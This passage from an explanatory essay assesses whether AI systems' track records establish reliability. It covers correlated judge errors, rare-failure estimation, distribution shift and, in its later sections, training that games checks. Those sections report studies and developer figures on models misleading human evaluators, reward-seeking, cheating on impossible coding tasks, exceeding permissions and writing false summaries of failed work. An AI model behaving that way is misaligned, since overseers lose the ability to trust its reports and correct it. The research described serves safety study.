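Littlewood and Strigini admit that their ignorance prior is "rather unrealistic", and they work out what an observer with better information would have to believe before testing. They suppose that software must have an even chance of running for a million hours without failure, and that it has passed a test of 1,000 hours. In one of their examples, the test raises the observer's estimate to the required 50% only if the observer already gave the software a 46% chance of lasting a million hours.

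The dam record provides nearly as little evidence against low failure rates. Suppose one hydrologist thinks it equally likely that the system never fails or that it fails once in 50,000 decisions on average. Before seeing the record, she puts the chance of 50,000 clean decisions at 68%. A system of the second kind would get through the record's 10,000 decisions without failing 82% of the time, so the clean record hardly counts against it, and her estimate rises to only 72%. Her colleague who started from ignorance sees the same record and puts the chance at one in six. Most of the difference between their estimates comes from what they believed beforehand.

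A confident prior is reasonable if good evidence supports it, but Littlewood and Strigini find each kind of evidence they consider weak for software. Experience with similar products helps only if somebody can say how similar they are, and there is no accepted measure of similarity for software. Engineers can build a bridge stronger than it needs to be, but software usually fails because of an unusual combination of events rather than too much load, so it is hard to know what a safety margin would be. Combining several kinds of evidence justifies more confidence, but not dramatically more. So if the hydrologists are to be nearly sure of fourteen years without a flood, most of their confidence has to come from something other than the record, such as an understanding of why the releases are right.

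### Requirements that no test can reach

For some systems, the required failure rate is so low that testing cannot establish it. American aviation rules require fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of flight. Littlewood and Strigini point out that this is less extreme than it sounds, because even at that rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years.

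Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long engineers would have to test a system with a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. If they tested one copy, they would wait an average of 1,141,550 years to see a failure. Testing 10,000 copies would reduce the wait to 114 years, but test budgets rarely cover more than ten. Fixing faults as they appear does not shorten testing enough either. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from the improvement seen in six experimental programs and found that discovering the last fault that mattered would take tens or hundreds of thousands of years.

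They allow an exception for systems that act rarely and that engineers can test quickly, such as the dam system. If a simulator can run one decision per second, it will get through 300,000 decisions in three and a half days instead of 82 years.

When Littlewood and Strigini returned to the subject in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), they wrote that cheaper computers had made very long simulated tests feasible, but that other doubts then become more important, such as whether the test equipment and the means of judging each result are trustworthy. The hydrologists would have to ask whether the simulated storms behave like real ones. If they think there is a 1% chance that the simulator leaves out something important, running it for longer will not remove that chance.

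In the same article, Littlewood and Strigini deny that their earlier work set a fixed limit below which nobody could establish the failure rate of software. Other writers had credited them with one, often one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands. They had meant that every kind of evidence has some limit to the reliability it can establish, and that this limit depends on the system, on what people can find out about it and on how much testing they can do. This is a fair description of the 1993 argument, which gives no general figure. They say that if they were rewriting it, they would put more emphasis on how confident anyone can be in a stated failure rate, given the doubts about the assumptions behind it.

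### Adding more checkers

Engineers have long hoped to get round these limits with redundancy. Butler and Finelli describe three separately written programs that vote on each output. If each program fails once in a million runs, and they fail independently, two or more will fail together only about three times in a trillion runs. Engineers can calculate this figure without testing for a trillion runs, but it holds only if the failures are independent.

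In an experiment that Butler and Finelli report, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether different versions of a program fail independently. They ran 27 versions on a million inputs, and the versions failed together much more often than independence would predict. A test with no joint failures may still be too short to show independence. Suppose two programs each fail once in 100,000 hours and fail together once in 10 million hours. They fail together 1,000 times as often as independent programs would, but no joint failure would probably occur in a test lasting 100 years.

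One reason is that some inputs are harder than others. According to *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software*, Eckhardt and Lee were the first to model this idea mathematically. Suppose the authority has two AI checkers look for mistakes in the releases, and 5% of the mistakes are hard to spot. Each checker misses 20% of the hard ones and none of the rest, so each misses 1% of all mistakes. Both checkers miss 20% × 20% = 4% of the hard mistakes, which is 0.2% of all mistakes. That is twenty times the 0.01% (1% of 1%) that both would miss if their misses were independent. The second checker is still worth having, since it cuts the misses by a factor of five, but the authority might have expected a factor of a hundred.

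In this example the checkers have nothing in common except the cases. Real language models also share training data and methods, and their errors overlap further. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to judge how pairs of sentences were related, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one. When the nine agreed unanimously, they were right 91% of the time. Shared difficulty accounted for only a small part of the gap between the panel and nine independent judges. (Kohli deliberately included many items on which people themselves disagree, so some of these "errors" may be defensible readings.)

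In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) ran similar tests in which models chose the better of two responses. Both papers use a standard formula to convert correlation into an effective number of independent judges. For *k* judges whose errors have an average correlation of *r*, that number is *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*).

| Panel | Judges | Average correlation of errors | Effective number |
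|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli: seven model families | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Hossain and colleagues: five open-weight models, two prompts each | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues: leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Hossain and colleagues: six leading and five open-weight models | 11 | 0.19 | 3.8 |

The three leading models were each right more than 90% of the time, but they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) had found that errors are more strongly correlated among more accurate models and among models from the same developer. Hossain and colleagues found little difference between leading models from the same company and those from different companies, so a second checker from another supplier may add less than its buyer hopes. The mixed panel supplied more independent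 evidence, though its majority vote was slightly less accurate than that of the three leading models alone (91.5% against 93.3%). For the dam, a conventional flood model would probably be a more useful second check than another language model, because it reaches its answer differently.

### Estimating failures too rare to count

Counting harmful and harmless decisions leaves out how close the harmless ones came to disaster. Hydrologists use such information to estimate the size of a once-in-a-century flood from 40 years of gauge readings. They fit a curve to the highest level of each year and extend it. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) applies the same branch of statistics, extreme value theory, to language models.

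A language model picks its words partly at random, so it may occasionally give a harmful answer to a query it usually refuses. Jones and colleagues therefore estimate, for each test query, the probability of a specified bad output. They plot the ten highest probabilities, on a suitable scale, against the number of queries. In theory, these points should lie roughly on a straight line, which they extend to the number of queries expected in use. In tests with requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, they used 900 queries to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, and 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value.

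That would be poor accuracy for many purposes, but simply counting 900 answers without a failure would give only an upper bound of 1 in 300. The method assumes that test queries and later queries come from the same distribution. This assumption is weakest for people trying to misuse a model, who pose the greatest danger and will change their queries when the first ones fail. In most of the tests, the researchers also measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, because that was easier than measuring the probability of every way of giving the same information.

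Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, estimate how likely a model is to give a harmful answer to a given query. They first show that testing one answer per query is not enough. When they sampled one answer to each of 313 harmful requests, Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, answered 1.6% of them harmfully. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 74% of the requests received at least one harmful answer.

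To avoid drawing so many samples, they use importance sampling. They alter the model's internal activity to make harmful answers common, then weight each harmful answer sampled from the altered model by how much less likely the original model was to produce it. This matched the results of direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate rates near 1 in 10,000. But the rates were very sensitive to wording. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimated chance of a harmful answer from the model Phi-4 rose from about one in a million to 19% after an innocent-looking paraphrase. An accurate rate for one wording may therefore be a poor guide to the rate for the next user's wording.

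Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, study failures that developers have tried to train out of a model. In their main example, the model has to write code that compares two secret codes without leaking information through its running time. Two thousand attempts typically contain no failure, but, as they put it, "zero is not a rate". Their method has three steps:

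1. Amplify. They compare the model before and after the safety training, and reverse the change in its word probabilities until failures become common.
2. Locate. They use unlabelled samples to decide how far to push the model, stopping before it fails nearly all the time.
3. Estimate. They label about 1,000 samples at that point, work out from the word probabilities how fast the failure rate falls as the push weakens, and extend the trend back to the real model.

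Of 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of the rates found by direct counting, the lowest of which was about 1 in 100,000. The method assumes that the logarithm of the failure rate keeps falling in a straight line, and one estimate was only about an eighth of the counted rate. Importance sampling on the same samples does not need that assumption, but one of its estimates was too low by a factor of more than 70, because the amplified model rarely made the mistakes that the real model makes. All the tests used one small model, Qwen3-8B, and short pieces of code.

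The methods of Angell and colleagues and of Reichherzer and colleagues both require access to a model's weights or its full word probabilities, which a customer such as the river authority may not have. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) avoids building an altered model by concentrating samples on half-written answers that seem likely to go wrong, but it still requires access to the model's internal states to find those answers.

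All these methods get more out of a small sample than counting does because they add information about the process that produced it. They also require somebody to specify the failure in advance and recognise it when it happens. The authority could use such a method to estimate how often its system would release too much water in a storm, but not how often it would make a kind of mistake nobody had thought to look for.

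## Why past accuracy may not hold in new conditions

The calculations about clean records assumed that the river authority's next fourteen years would resemble its last 1,000 days. That assumption could fail if a wildfire burned the hills above two of its reservoirs. Scorched soil absorbs less rain, so runoff from the next storm would reach the river faster than it did in any storm in the record. The hydrologists would then need to know whether a system that did well on 10,000 decisions can also handle a storm on burnt ground.

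### Changed inputs and changed answers

Let *x* be the input to a system and *y* the right answer. In the record, inputs have some distribution *p*(*x*), and each input has some chance *p*(*y* | *x*) of calling for a given answer. Let *q* stand for the same quantities in the new cases. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) gives the usual definitions of two kinds of distribution shift:

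- Covariate shift: *q*(*x*) ≠ *p*(*x*), but *q*(*y* | *x*) = *p*(*y* | *x*). The inputs change, and each input still has the same right answer.
- Concept shift: *q*(*x*) = *p*(*x*), but *q*(*y* | *x*) ≠ *p*(*y* | *x*). The inputs look the same as before but call for different answers.

An unusually wet winter is a covariate shift, while a new suburb on the flood plain is a concept shift, because a release of water that used to cover a field would now cover houses. Putting a system into use can itself change the inputs. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) gives the example of a model that analyses coughs and receives different recordings once people use it through their phones.

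The wildfire could count as either kind, depending on which data the system receives. If it receives satellite maps of vegetation, burnt ground is a new input. If it receives only forecasts, reservoir levels and gauge readings, its inputs on the morning of a storm may look ordinary, even though the right water releases have changed.

### A ninefold rise in errors

Say the system errs on 0.1% of ordinary decisions and on 40% of decisions about storms on burnt ground, a kind of case that never occurred in its record. When that kind becomes 2% of all decisions, the overall error rate is

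0.98 × 0.1% + 0.02 × 40% = 0.898%

This is about nine times the old rate, and 89% of the errors now come from 2% of the decisions.

The hydrologists could not have predicted the rise from the record, because the record would have been the same whether the system handled burnt ground perfectly or got every such decision wrong. For all they could tell, the overall error rate might have ended up anywhere from 0.098% to 2.098%. A million more ordinary decisions would have let them measure the 0.1% more precisely, but would not have narrowed that range.

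### Reweighting the record

If the new conditions only make familiar cases more or less common, the hydrologists can correct for the change. They give each past case the weight *w*(*x*) = *q*(*x*) / *p*(*x*), where *p*(*x*) is how common such cases were and *q*(*x*) is how common they will be. In the record they reviewed with hindsight, the system erred on 50 of the 200 decisions made under a flood warning and on 150 of the other 9,800. If they expect warnings to cover 20% of decisions instead of 2%, each past decision under a warning counts ten times and each of the others about 0.82 times. The estimated error rate rises from 2% to 6.2%.

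Reweighting past cases doesn't work for burnt ground, because none of those cases include it. *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers* (2021) gives the example of medical data that contain no women, which no weighting can make representative of a population that includes them. A handful of relevant cases may not help much either. In a simulation in *Mandoline* (2021), a common reweighting method put so much weight on a few such cases that its estimate was worse than the uncorrected one.

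Covariate shift can make an accurate system fail even though the right answers have not changed. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) give an example in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* that can be adapted to a river. Suppose every level in the record was an odd number of centimetres and was safe, while every future level will be an even number and will cause a flood. No level has two different answers, so this is a covariate shift, and the old and new levels cover almost the same range. The rule "every level is safe" fits the record perfectly but will be wrong for every future level. Hydrologists can dismiss this possibility because they know from sources other than the system's record that rivers do not behave like that.

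### A bound on the error in new conditions

In *A theory of learning from different domains*, Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010) derived an upper limit on the error rate in new conditions. It applies to rules that give yes-or-no answers, such as whether a release is safe. Let *S* be the old cases, *T* the new ones, *h* the rule that the system learned and *H* the set of rules it could have learned. Apart from an allowance for estimating from limited samples, the bound is

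ε_T(*h*) ≤ ε_S(*h*) + ½*d*(*S*, *T*) + λ

- ε_T(*h*) is the rule's error rate on the new cases, which the overseer wants to know.
- ε_S(*h*) is its error rate on the old cases. A track record estimates this term and neither of the others.
- ½*d*(*S*, *T*) measures how different the old and new cases look to the rules in *H*. Take any two of those rules and compare how often they disagree on old cases with how often they disagree on new ones. The term is the largest gap that any pair produces. Researchers can estimate it without knowing the right answers, by training a classifier to tell old cases from new. The better it succeeds, the larger the term.
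- λ is the error rate on old cases plus the error rate on new cases of the single rule in *H* that does best on both together. If it is large, no available rule suits both, as may happen after a concept shift. Measuring it requires right answers for new cases.

In the wildfire example, ε_S is 0.1%. If two of the rules agree on all ordinary decisions and disagree on all decisions about burnt ground, ½*d* is 2%. If some available rule is right everywhere, λ is zero. The bound is then 2.1%, compared with an actual error rate of 0.898%. The bound amounts to assuming that the system will get every decision about burnt ground wrong, because the record doesn't justify a more optimistic assumption.

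Even this modest guarantee depends on knowing that burnt ground will make up 2% of decisions and having some reason to think λ is small. A better learning method would not remove the need for such knowledge. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* proves that under covariate shift, without right answers for some new cases, no method can guarantee success from a small *d* alone or a small λ alone.

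### Why equally accurate models diverge

Many different rules can fit the same past data, and which one a system learns is partly a matter of luck. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it could produce many different models that do equally well on new cases of the kind they were trained on. They trained sets of models that differed only in arbitrary choices, such as the random numbers used at the start of training, then stress-tested them for behaviour that ordinary tests do not cover. In image recognition, medical imaging, language processing and predictions from health records, models with nearly the same ordinary scores behaved differently under stress. This suggests that a flaw in the data was not the whole explanation, since it should have made all the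 models fail in the same way.

The supplier of the dam system could likewise train two copies that give the same outputs on all 1,000 days but different outputs for burnt ground. The record would support both copies equally, so the authority could not use it to tell which one it had bought.

Models can also reach the same score by relying on different features of the input. In shortcut learning, described in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020), a model relies on a feature that accompanies the right answer in the training data but not everywhere else. D'Amour and colleagues cite a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied heavily on the ink doctors had used to mark lesions they judged cancerous. The ink improved the network's score on test photographs, but it would be missing if the network were used before a doctor had examined the patient.

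Those findings are six years old, but the same problems turn up in current models. Baxter, Rucker and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AIMIP models over the satellite era*, compared eight AI models of the atmosphere, all of which had learned from the same reconstruction of past weather. Given only the observed ocean temperatures and sea ice, the eight models produced anything from 0.28°C of cooling to 1.18°C of warming over land between 1981 and 2014. The actual warming was 0.96°C, and physics-based models ranged from 0.63°C to 1.06°C. (The AI models differed in design as well as in their random starting points. They had also learned to predict short steps, so their training never directly tested them on decades of warming.)

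Baxter and colleagues also ran a separate model, ACE2-ERA5, which takes carbon dioxide as a further input. It reproduced the warming, but when they held carbon dioxide constant and let the oceans warm, the warming over land disappeared. In a comparable test, physics-based models keep about two-thirds of their land warming. ACE2-ERA5 had apparently used carbon dioxide as a shortcut, since carbon dioxide rose along with ocean temperature throughout the training period. Its accuracy over those years would be a poor guide to a future in which the two no longer rose together.

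A system that pursues goals can learn the wrong goal in much the same way. Langosco and colleagues demonstrated this in 2022 and called it goal misgeneralization. *The Veto Variable* (2026) quotes their description of such a system, which "retains its capabilities out-of-distribution yet pursues the wrong goal". Suppose the supplier rewarded the dam system for keeping every home dry, but only the old town ever flooded in the training data. The system might have learned to protect the old town. Once the suburb existed, the system could send the floodwater there with great precision. If the system had become bad at its job, its releases would probably look odd and the hydrologists might notice, but in this case the releases would look as competent as ever.

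Evidence about current language models is less direct. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) discusses goal misgeneralization alongside emergent misalignment, in which further training on a narrow task, such as giving harmful advice, makes a model behave badly on unrelated subjects. This generalization is unintended, but the training examples are often bad themselves, so it is weak evidence about systems that learned from good ones.

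### The cyclone experiment

Outsiders often cannot tell whether a model has failed on a new kind of case, because they do not know exactly what was in its training data. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) solved this problem in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* by removing cases from the training data themselves. They used FourCastNet, an AI model that predicts the state of the atmosphere six hours ahead and repeats the step for longer forecasts. It learns from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physics-based model.

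The researchers prepared five versions of the data for 1979 to 2015. A cyclone is stronger the lower the air pressure at its centre, so they identified strong cyclones, roughly Categories 3 to 5 on the hurricane scale, by a pressure below 988 hectopascals (hPa) in the tropics. They trained five models on each version from different random starting points and tested all 25 on storms from 2018 to 2023 with pressures below 970 hPa, roughly Category 5.

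| Training data | What the researchers removed | Forecasts of Category 5 storms |
|---|---|---|
| Full | Nothing | Fairly good, though somewhat too weak |
| Random | A random 25%, but no strong cyclones | About as good as with full data |
| No strong cyclones | All strong tropical cyclones, also 25% | Much too weak |
| No strong Western Pacific cyclones | Strong cyclones in that ocean only | Some skill on storms there |
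| No strong North Atlantic cyclones | Strong cyclones in that ocean only | Some skill on storms there |

The models trained without strong cyclones failed badly at forecasting them. In 2023, Hurricane Lee's wind speed rose by 85 miles per hour in a day. Nearly all the forecasts from models trained on the full data, or with a random quarter of it removed, reached Category 5. The models trained without strong cyclones predicted that Lee would weaken at first, and their forecasts kept its pressure above 980 hPa for all five days. The pattern was similar across all 20 test storms. When the researchers started a forecast from a storm already stronger than any in the training data, these models predicted that it would weaken. Having less data does not explain the failure, because the models trained with a random quarter removed did well.

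The usual tests did not reveal this problem. The models trained without strong cyclones did about as well as the others at forecasting global weather, weaker cyclones and even the paths of the strongest cyclones. An overseer comparing these scores would have had no reason to prefer one model to another. The bad forecasts also came with no sign that they were bad.

The training data included pressures below 988 hPa in storms outside the tropics, but these did not help. Such storms draw their energy mainly from contrasts between warm and cold air, while tropical cyclones draw theirs from the heat released when water vapour condenses. But models trained on strong cyclones from another ocean, and none from the Western Pacific, still predicted that all 13 Western Pacific test storms would intensify. For 3 of them, they did about as well as models trained on everything. Sun and colleagues conclude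 that the model can apply what it has learned to other places where the same physical process occurs.

Sun and colleagues also checked whether the forecasts obeyed a basic physical law. Above the surface layer of a cyclone, the inward push of the pressure should nearly balance the outward effects of rotation. Near the storm's centre, even the models trained on full data broke this law, although they forecast strong cyclones fairly well. Their success therefore seems to have come from training on similar storms, and Sun and colleagues doubt that enforcing the law would have fixed the forecasts of models trained without them.

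### What newer weather models can do

FourCastNet is an early model, and the experiment covers one kind of weather. Repeating it with newer models would be expensive, so most later studies look for events that happen to fall outside the historical record. In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) collected about 249,000 readings from 2020 that broke local records for heat, cold or wind. Three leading AI models were mostly more accurate than the main European physics-based model on ordinary days, but less accurate on the record-breaking readings. Their errors were larger when a record was broken by a wider margin. The AI models also tended to make mistakes on the same events, so comparing their forecasts with each other would have caught few of the mistakes.

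Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, dispute that these errors show the models cannot extrapolate. Each of the three models gave a single forecast and was trained to predict something close to the average of the possible outcomes. If tomorrow is equally likely to reach 38°C or 42°C, the best such forecast is 40°C. Anyone who checks only the days that reached 42°C will find every forecast too low, however well the model can extrapolate.

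They tested four newer AI systems that produce a range of possible outcomes, using records broken in 2022. Two days ahead, the AI systems' scores for record heat were 18% to 34% better than those of the physics-based system. For heat far beyond the old records, they were 55% to 62% better, though only 28 readings were that extreme. Much of that lead came from fewer false alarms, as the physics-based system predicted such heat about eight times as often as it occurred. The results for wind were mixed. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, likewise found AI systems better at forecasting record heat, and measurements from weather stations confirmed it.

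Cyclones remain harder for AI to forecast. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) found that the best AI system predicted position better than the physics-based system for about 90% of the 2025 storms scored, but still underestimated the strongest winds. *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (Messori, Lau and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 73 studies and concluded that physics-based models keep their advantage on record-breaking events. Its search excluded preprints, so it missed the latest comparisons.

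These results can be partly reconciled. Van Velthoven and colleagues point out that weather that breaks a local record may resemble weather from elsewhere in a global model's training data. Zhang and colleagues mention that the AI model GraphCast predicted Dubai's unprecedented rain of 2024 well, possibly for this reason. The newer systems' success with record heat is good evidence that they can handle new combinations of familiar processes, but weaker evidence that they can handle processes absent from their training data, since nobody removed anything from that data.

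### Possible remedies

The obvious remedy is to train on a wider range of cases, which researchers can simulate where historical records lack them. Hakim and Agrawal (2026), in *Gray Swan Factory*, slightly altered the starting conditions of Hurricane Fiona in a weather model until it followed a path like that of Hurricane Sandy, with a central pressure more than 20 hPa lower than Sandy's. Such storms are only as realistic as the model that produces them. Sun and colleagues doubt that AI generators of the kind used for images can yet produce realistic extremes beyond their training data, and they have more hope for physics-based simulations. The river authority could simulate storms on burnt ground too, but only after somebody had thought of fire and worked out how burnt soil sheds water. The system's reliability on such days would then depend partly on that person's understanding.

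Another remedy is for the system to recognise unfamiliar inputs and pass them to people. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes learning methods that must either produce a rule with a low error rate on the new cases or reject those cases. In practice, many detectors check whether the model is uncertain or whether the input lies far from the training data in the model's internal representation. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue that neither sign means the input is unfamiliar. A model can be unsure about a familiar kind of storm and confident about a new one. They found that larger models and more data do not fix this. A detector that checks only inputs would also miss the new suburb, because the gauge readings have not changed.

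Continued monitoring can catch a concept shift if somebody checks the outcomes. At ten decisions a day, the wildfire would raise the system's errors from about one every 100 days to one every 11. Hydrologists who checked each release afterwards would probably notice within a few months. But the first errors might cause floods, and decisions about burnt ground would cluster during storms, so several could go wrong before anybody reviewed one. The authority could limit the damage by first letting the system handle burnt ground at a single small dam. Where the right answers arrive late or never, a monitor can track only the inputs and how the model uses them, so it will miss the same changes an input detector misses.

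### Understanding can fail too

Defenders of opaque systems can reply that people who understand a subject also make mistakes in new conditions. Physics-based weather models embody much of what experts know, yet their record is far from perfect. Besides predicting extreme heat eight times too often, they overestimate by a factor of almost two how much the upper tropical atmosphere has warmed since 1981, according to Baxter and colleagues. ACE2-ERA5 comes closer to the observed warming.

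So understanding does not guarantee accuracy, and an overseer who rejects an AI forecast in favour of a physics-based one may end up with a worse forecast. But scientists have traced the excess warming in the physics-based models to how they represent clouds and convection, so they know which of the models' other predictions to doubt. ACE2-ERA5 estimates the same warming more accurately, but that warming too almost vanishes when the model's carbon dioxide input stays constant. Baxter and colleagues discovered this only because they deliberately changed that input.

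## When a system is trained to pass the check

A record can also mislead when nothing about the river has changed. Suppose the hydrologists run the proposed releases through their flood model each morning and approve or reject them, and the supplier retrains the system on these verdicts so that it proposes releases like the approved ones more often. The approval rate will rise, and the hydrologists may conclude that the system is becoming more reliable. But the supplier has trained the system on the same judgements that make up its record, so errors that the flood model misses can become more common while the record improves.

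### Visible and invisible errors

An error is visible if the check catches it and invisible otherwise. For example, the flood model might leave out driftwood, so it would pass a release that washes enough wood downstream to block a bridge. Suppose 8% of releases contain visible errors at first and 2% contain invisible ones. After a year of retraining, no releases contain visible errors, but 12% contain invisible ones.

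| | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Correct releases | 90% | 88% |
| Visible errors | 8% | 0% |
| Invisible errors | 2% | 12% |
| Releases approved | 92% | 100% |
| Approved releases that are wrong | 2.2% | 12% |

The hydrologists now approve every release, and an approved release is more than five times as likely to be wrong as before. More approvals would not reveal the problem, because they provide no information about invisible errors. By the rule of three, 10,000 approvals in a row would only put the rate of visible errors below about 3 in 10,000.

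If the supplier could simply discard the rejected releases and keep the rest in proportion, about 98% of the remainder would be correct. Training can instead make invisible errors more common, because it often compares several attempts at the same question. Suppose one morning in ten is so hard that the system never finds a correct release, and that four-fifths of its attempts on such mornings contain visible errors and one-fifth invisible ones. Only the attempts with invisible errors are approved, so training makes them the usual answer on hard mornings, and they reach 10% of all releases. The other two points could come from habits that spread to easier mornings, where an invisible error gets the same approval as a correct release.

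Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derive a formula for such changes that biologists already knew as the Price equation. Let *s* be 1 for an answer that has some trait and 0 for one that does not, and let ω be the factor by which a training step multiplies that answer's probability. The change in the trait's frequency *T* is then

Δ*T* = Cov(ω, *s*)

Suppose the trait is an invisible error that appears in 20% of attempts on a hard morning. If training multiplies the probability of those attempts by 5 and that of the others by 0, the covariance between the trait and the multiplier is 0.2 × 5 − 0.2 = 0.8, so the error's frequency rises from 20% to 100%. The formula does not depend on whether anybody wanted the trait. Soubki and colleagues ran a simulation that rewarded only the quality of an action, and an unrewarded trait became more common when it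 tended to accompany quality.

### An experiment with human checkers

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this happens when the checkers are people. In the usual form of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people judge a sample of a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their judgements, and developers train the first model to score well with the second.

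The researchers used two small models. One chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. They tried two training signals for it, one learned from people's verdicts on such arguments and the other from the general preferences of users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare models' answers. The other model wrote programs, and the researchers rewarded it when a program passed its two simplest tests, because a pilot study had shown that human evaluators mostly write a few simple tests.

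Thirty-five experienced readers and 10 programming students then judged answers from before and after training, without knowing which were which. The readers had three minutes per question, and the students had ten minutes per program. The researchers got the right answers from people who had worked without a time limit.

| Task and training signal | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers approved, before and after |
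|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, verdicts on arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Passages, general preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. Both the original and the trained model invented evidence for wrong answers about the passages, but the trained model's evidence was more convincing and its arguments were more consistent. The trained model's wrong programs were harder to read, and some passed every test the evaluators wrote. The evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original's, so they had not become careless.

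The evaluators were weak checkers, though. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (word fragments), which most people would need 15 minutes to read, so evaluators with more time would probably have caught more errors. The models are also very small by 2026 standards. The experiment is useful because Wen and colleagues also tested rewarding true correctness instead. Correctness then improved, and the model's wrong answers misled people far less often. This suggests that flaws in the training signal caused the problem.

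### Siding with the grader

In much current training, the checker is a program called a grader that scores the model's answers. A model might learn a separate trick for each weakness in its grader, or it might learn to work out what the grader rewards and supply that. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls the second tendency reward-seeking. It is hard to detect from a model's track record, because as long as the grader rewards what the developers want, a reward-seeking model gives the same answers as one that follows the developers' intentions.

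To separate them, the researchers varied what a model had learned about its grader. They took snapshots of OpenAI's model o3 from a capability-focused training run with no safety training, and trained copies of each snapshot on invented documents. In one set of documents, the grader rewarded finishing tasks while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. In the other set, these preferences were reversed. The researchers then gave each copy a task in which it had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool but could finish only by breaking that promise.

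An early snapshot broke its promise 40% of the time if the documents described the grader as rewarding task completion, and 24% if they described it as rewarding honesty. For a late snapshot, the figures were 87% and 9%. A similar change appeared in trivial coding style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 sets of tasks, later snapshots sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership or an invented European law. When the documents set two of those other parties against each other, the models' choices changed much less during training.

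The evidence that reward-seeking grows during training comes from one run of one model, mostly on short programming tasks, and the trend was weak in some of them. A researcher writing as vigji repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published snapshots, and did not find the effect (*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, 2026). The effect may depend on how developers train a model. But Højmark and colleagues had to adjust their documents many times before the method worked, and they warn that a negative result on a new model could also come from a poor set-up.

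Training on more varied cases can help a system cope with new conditions, but it may also encourage reward-seeking. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and six co-authors from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, sets out a mathematical framework for how traits spread. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many tasks, including reward-seeking. For example, a thousand rounds of training on one task can reinforce a trick specific to that task a thousand times. If the same rounds are spread over 100 tasks, they can reinforce each such trick only ten times, but they can still reinforce the habit of working out what the grader rewards a thousand times. In the toy model of *Physics of RL*, reward-seeking can start out very rare and still become dominant if training is varied enough.

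Doing the task as intended also works across many tasks, so training on varied tasks need not favour reward-seeking over honest work. But such training doesn't favour honest work either, unless some of the tasks have graders that catch what other graders miss.

### Developers' figures on cheating and false reports

Developers now test for some of this behaviour directly, often by giving a model a task it cannot complete honestly. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's tests, reports that Claude Mythos Preview cheated on 37.5% of impossible coding problems, compared with 45.0% for the earlier Claude Opus 4.6. With instructions not to cheat, the rates fell to 20.0% for Mythos Preview and 37.5% for Opus 4.6.

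OpenAI tested whether models would exceed their permissions when given a difficult or impossible task. GPT-5.6 Sol, tested without OpenAI's product safeguards, did so 48% of the time, and its successor, GPT-6 Astra, did so 0% of the time. But OpenAI's report on the newer model's tests, *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), cautions that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

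False reports of completed work have also become rarer in evaluations. Digital Applied (2026) quotes Anthropic's results for models asked to summarise a coding session in which tests had failed and parts of the work were missing. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote dishonest summaries 65.2% of the time, compared with 4.6% for the newer Claude Fable 5 and 6.0% for Claude Mythos 5. A team that cannot read all of an AI's code will often rely on its summary. If half of all sessions went wrong and every dishonest summary reported success, about 4% of Fable 5's reports of success would be false (2.3 in every 52.3).

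### Models that recognise tests

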